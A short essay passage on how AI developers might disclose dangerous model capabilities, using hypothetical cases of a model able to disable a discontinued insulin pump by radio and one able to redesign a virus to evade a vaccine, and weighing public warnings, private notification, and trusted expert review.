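Sometimes people need a detail to protect themselves that would also help an attacker. Suppose the developer finds that its model can stop a certain type of insulin pump by radio. The maker has gone out of business, and nobody can repair the pumps. Patients could switch to another type, but only if they knew which type was vulnerable, and telling them would also tell attackers. A warning that "some medical devices" are vulnerable would frighten many patients without telling any of them what to do.

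The developer could ask clinics to write privately to their patients. But clinics won't have the addresses of people who bought their pumps second-hand, and at least one of the several thousand letters would probably appear online.

People may also need dangerous details to judge whether a claim is true. If a developer announces that its model can redesign a virus to evade a vaccine, outside biologists can't confirm this without seeing the changes to the virus, and publishing those changes could help someone make it. A few trusted experts could check the work in private and announce their conclusion. Everyone else would have to trust the experts instead of the developer, but the experts would have less reason to exaggerate or conceal the danger.

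In the pump case, dividing the information differently won't help the patients whom the developer can't reach privately. The developer can still refuse to release a model that makes the attack easier, and it can pay for replacement pumps. If it does neither, it can't defend its silence by saying a warning would have been too dangerous.
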